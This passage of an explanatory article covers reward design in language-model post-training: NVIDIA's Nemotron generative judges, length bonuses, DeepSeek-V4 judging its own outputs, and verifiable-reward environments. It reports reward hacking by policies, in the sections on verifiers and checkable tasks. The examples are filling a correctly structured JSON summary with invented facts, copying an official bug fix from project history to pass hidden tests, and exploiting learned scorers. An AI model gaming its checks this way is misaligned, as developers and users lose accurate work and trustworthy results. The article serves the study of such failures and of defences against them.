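Suppose the correct scores are 4 and 2, with a ranking of 2. A judge that gives scores of 5 and 2 and a ranking of 1 gets a reward of −2. One that reverses the scores and gives a ranking of 5 gets −7. Large mistakes therefore lower the reward more than small ones, unlike when the reward depends only on choosing the better response. But the formula still leaves out the written reasons.

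NVIDIA arranged the policy's 16 responses to each prompt in a circle and compared each one with the next, which took 16 judgements instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each response appeared once in first position and once in second, and its reward was the average of its two scores. If two responses tied, NVIDIA used the ranking to adjust their scores. For example, two scores of 4 with a ranking of 3 became 4.5 and 3.5.

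A weakness of the circle is that responses are compared with different opponents, which may affect their scores. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA compared every response with the same one from Gemma 4 31B, Google's open model. This also takes one comparison per response. At the same time, NVIDIA penalized the judge for long reasoning, which made policy training faster, and replaced the judge's overall score with the average of its scores on separate rubrics. It doesn't report separate results for these changes.

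From *Nemotron 3 Super* onward, the judge could also follow principles supplied in the prompt. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA repeatedly trained the policy, looked for weaknesses in its chat responses, and collected data to address them. NVIDIA says that changing the principles let it adjust what the judge rewarded without retraining the judge each time.

### Correcting for length

The reward included more than the judge's score. While training Nano, NVIDIA noticed that the policy's responses quickly grew longer. Most of the extra length was in the policy's reasoning, which the judge couldn't see, so NVIDIA didn't consider this reward hacking. The policy may have learned to reason longer because doing so improved its answers, but most chat questions don't need much reasoning.

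NVIDIA therefore gave shorter responses a bonus relative to others for the same prompt. For a response whose reasoning has length ℓ, it first calculated

w = 1 − (ℓ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min),

where ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the shortest and longest reasoning lengths in the group. It then subtracted the group's average w and multiplied the result by 0.5. If three responses use 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens of reasoning, their adjustments are +0.25, 0 and −0.25. NVIDIA did the same for the length of the final answer.

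Since the adjustments add up to zero, they don't penalize every response to a question that needs a long answer. The shortest response could earn an extra bonus, but only if its quality score was near the top of the group. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

### The policy as its own judge

For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models and made the policy its own judge. The same network writes responses and evaluates them against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both abilities together. DeepSeek says it made the change because scalar models need extensive human annotation and a judge can use the reasoning ability the policy already has. It says this approach performed better with only a small set of human annotations.

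The judge also changes with the policy, so it may keep up better with new kinds of responses than a fixed reward model would. But a policy that doesn't recognize an error when it writes one may also miss it when judging. In experiments by Rentschler and Roberts, accuracy collapsed even with a mixed group of judges that included the policy. DeepSeek trains its judge on rubrics and some human annotations, which those judges didn't have, so its system may be less vulnerable. DeepSeek describes the scores as highly robust but reports no comparison with a separate judge.

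### How programs took over checkable tasks

Long training gives a policy more time to exploit a neural reward model. *DeepSeek-R1*, a January 2025 report on DeepSeek's reasoning models, gives this reason for training the experimental R1-Zero without one. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the only rewards were for correct answers and for following the required format. DeepSeek had also tried scoring individual reasoning steps but gave up because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning or tell whether one was correct, and a learned step scorer led to reward hacking and needed retraining.

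Developers now use verifiable rewards for much more than math. They organize this training into environments, each of which combines a set of tasks with any tools the policy needs and a way to score the results. NVIDIA used these for *Nemotron 3 Nano*:

| Tasks | Approximate number | How NVIDIA scores them |
|---|---|---|
| Competition math | 121,000 | Correctness of the answer |
| Competition coding | 22,000 | Up to 50 unit tests |
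| Multiple-choice questions, mostly science | 135,000 | Correctness of the choice |
| Structured output in JSON | 9,000 | Match with the required structure |
| Instructions with checkable constraints | 46,000 | Program |
| Subtle instructions over several turns | 3,000 | Language model |
| Questions about long documents | 12,000 | Language model |
| Office and banking tools | 1,700 | Final state of a database |

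Language models judge about 15,000 of the roughly 350,000 tasks, or 4%. These tasks' share of training could differ, because NVIDIA sets the mix of subjects in each batch separately. The count also excludes the RLHF stage, where the generative judge provides the rewards.

*Nemotron 3 Super* expanded this to 21 environments and 37 datasets. NVIDIA trained on all of them at once because training on a single environment caused severe declines on other benchmarks. It calls this stage reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, but not every reward came from a program. One environment scored responses against a rubric, and NVIDIA also used the generative judge throughout the stage.

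In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI likewise extended verifiable rewards beyond math, to areas including code and following precise instructions. For code, it tried rewarding the share of tests passed and rewarding only solutions that pass every test. A solution that passes eight of ten tests gets 0.8 under the first method and 0 under the second. The first gives the policy credit for progress on hard problems, while the second removes any incentive to produce a partial solution.

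### Mistakes that verifiers miss

Even a completely reliable program can check only part of what a developer wants. NVIDIA's JSON environment rewarded document summaries for having exactly the right structure and didn't score their content, so a policy could fill the correct fields with invented facts and still earn the full reward. NVIDIA chose this check for simplicity, and other parts of training would have to teach accuracy.

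A policy can also earn reward by finding the answer instead of doing the task. In the software engineering environment for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, hidden tests check whether the policy has fixed a bug in a real project. The project's history may already contain the official fix, so the policy could copy it and pass. To prevent this, NVIDIA deleted all later changes from the history and blocked commands that could download them again.

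Some answers are easy for a person to check but hard for a simple program, such as a science answer that uses different units from the reference or words the same idea differently. For its reasoning specialist in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to judge math and science answers, and ran the programs to determine coding rewards. The judge can still make mistakes, but checking an answer against a reference is usually much easier than deciding which of two essays is better.

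### Where developers still need a learned scorer

Developers now use learned scorers mostly for open-ended conversation and creative writing, which have no single correct answer. NVIDIA also uses its judge to shape how a model responds to safety questions and describes its identity.

Reward models can also help when most of the training uses verifiable rewards. NVIDIA trained one Ultra specialist to follow instructions and to decline to answer when uncertain. NVIDIA included some RLHF data to keep the specialist from overfitting to those tasks and preserve the general quality of its responses. Format checks alone, for example, would not reward clear writing.

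NVIDIA didn't use a preference model for some tasks that lack a simple check, such as office work that requires a spreadsheet or report a professional would accept. It had a stronger model complete each assignment, then trained an Ultra specialist to take similar actions at important points. This avoids scoring the finished document, but the specialist may miss good approaches that the stronger model didn't use.

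Human preferences can also enter training without a separate reward model. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) gives the training sequence for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 as SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The policy is therefore trained on preference pairs before it is trained with verifiers.

In the newest recipes, a learned scorer influences the final model partly through specialist models trained with it. NVIDIA and DeepSeek train separate specialists and then combine them through distillation, in which one model generates responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. Before distillation, Nemotron 3.5 Super went through reinforcement learning, with verifiers scoring some responses and a reward model scoring others. The specialist trained with the generative judge was then the teacher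 for 20% of prompts in the first round of distillation and 30% in the second.

### Why a strong model doesn't validate its reward model

NVIDIA chose a generative judge for Nano because other researchers had found that such judges generalize better than Bradley-Terry models and are less prone to reward hacking. NVIDIA showed that its judge improved on RM-Bench and JudgeBench during training, but it didn't train a second Nano policy with a scalar reward model for comparison. Nano's benchmark results also depend on its pretraining, SFT data and verifiable rewards, so they don't isolate the judge's contribution.

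Changes from one Nemotron model to the next are also hard to interpret. Between Super and Ultra, NVIDIA changed the judge's starting checkpoint, the judge's training data, the policy, and the way it combined different skills. Any of these could explain a better result.

The recipes also come from only three companies, and four of the seven are NVIDIA's, so they are a poor guide to how common each design is. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's work on preference pretraining date from 2021 and 2022. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google ran their experiments on T5 and don't describe how Google trains Gemini. We can't tell from any of this work whether these companies still use scalar reward models or have moved to generative judges.

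*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) points out a similar problem with training data. Most published recipes mix many datasets, so they show only the combined effect. The researchers trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on five datasets separately, starting from the same model each time. Training on the software engineering dataset raised its score on SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%. A similar test of reward models would train the same policy on the same prompts several times and change only the scorer.
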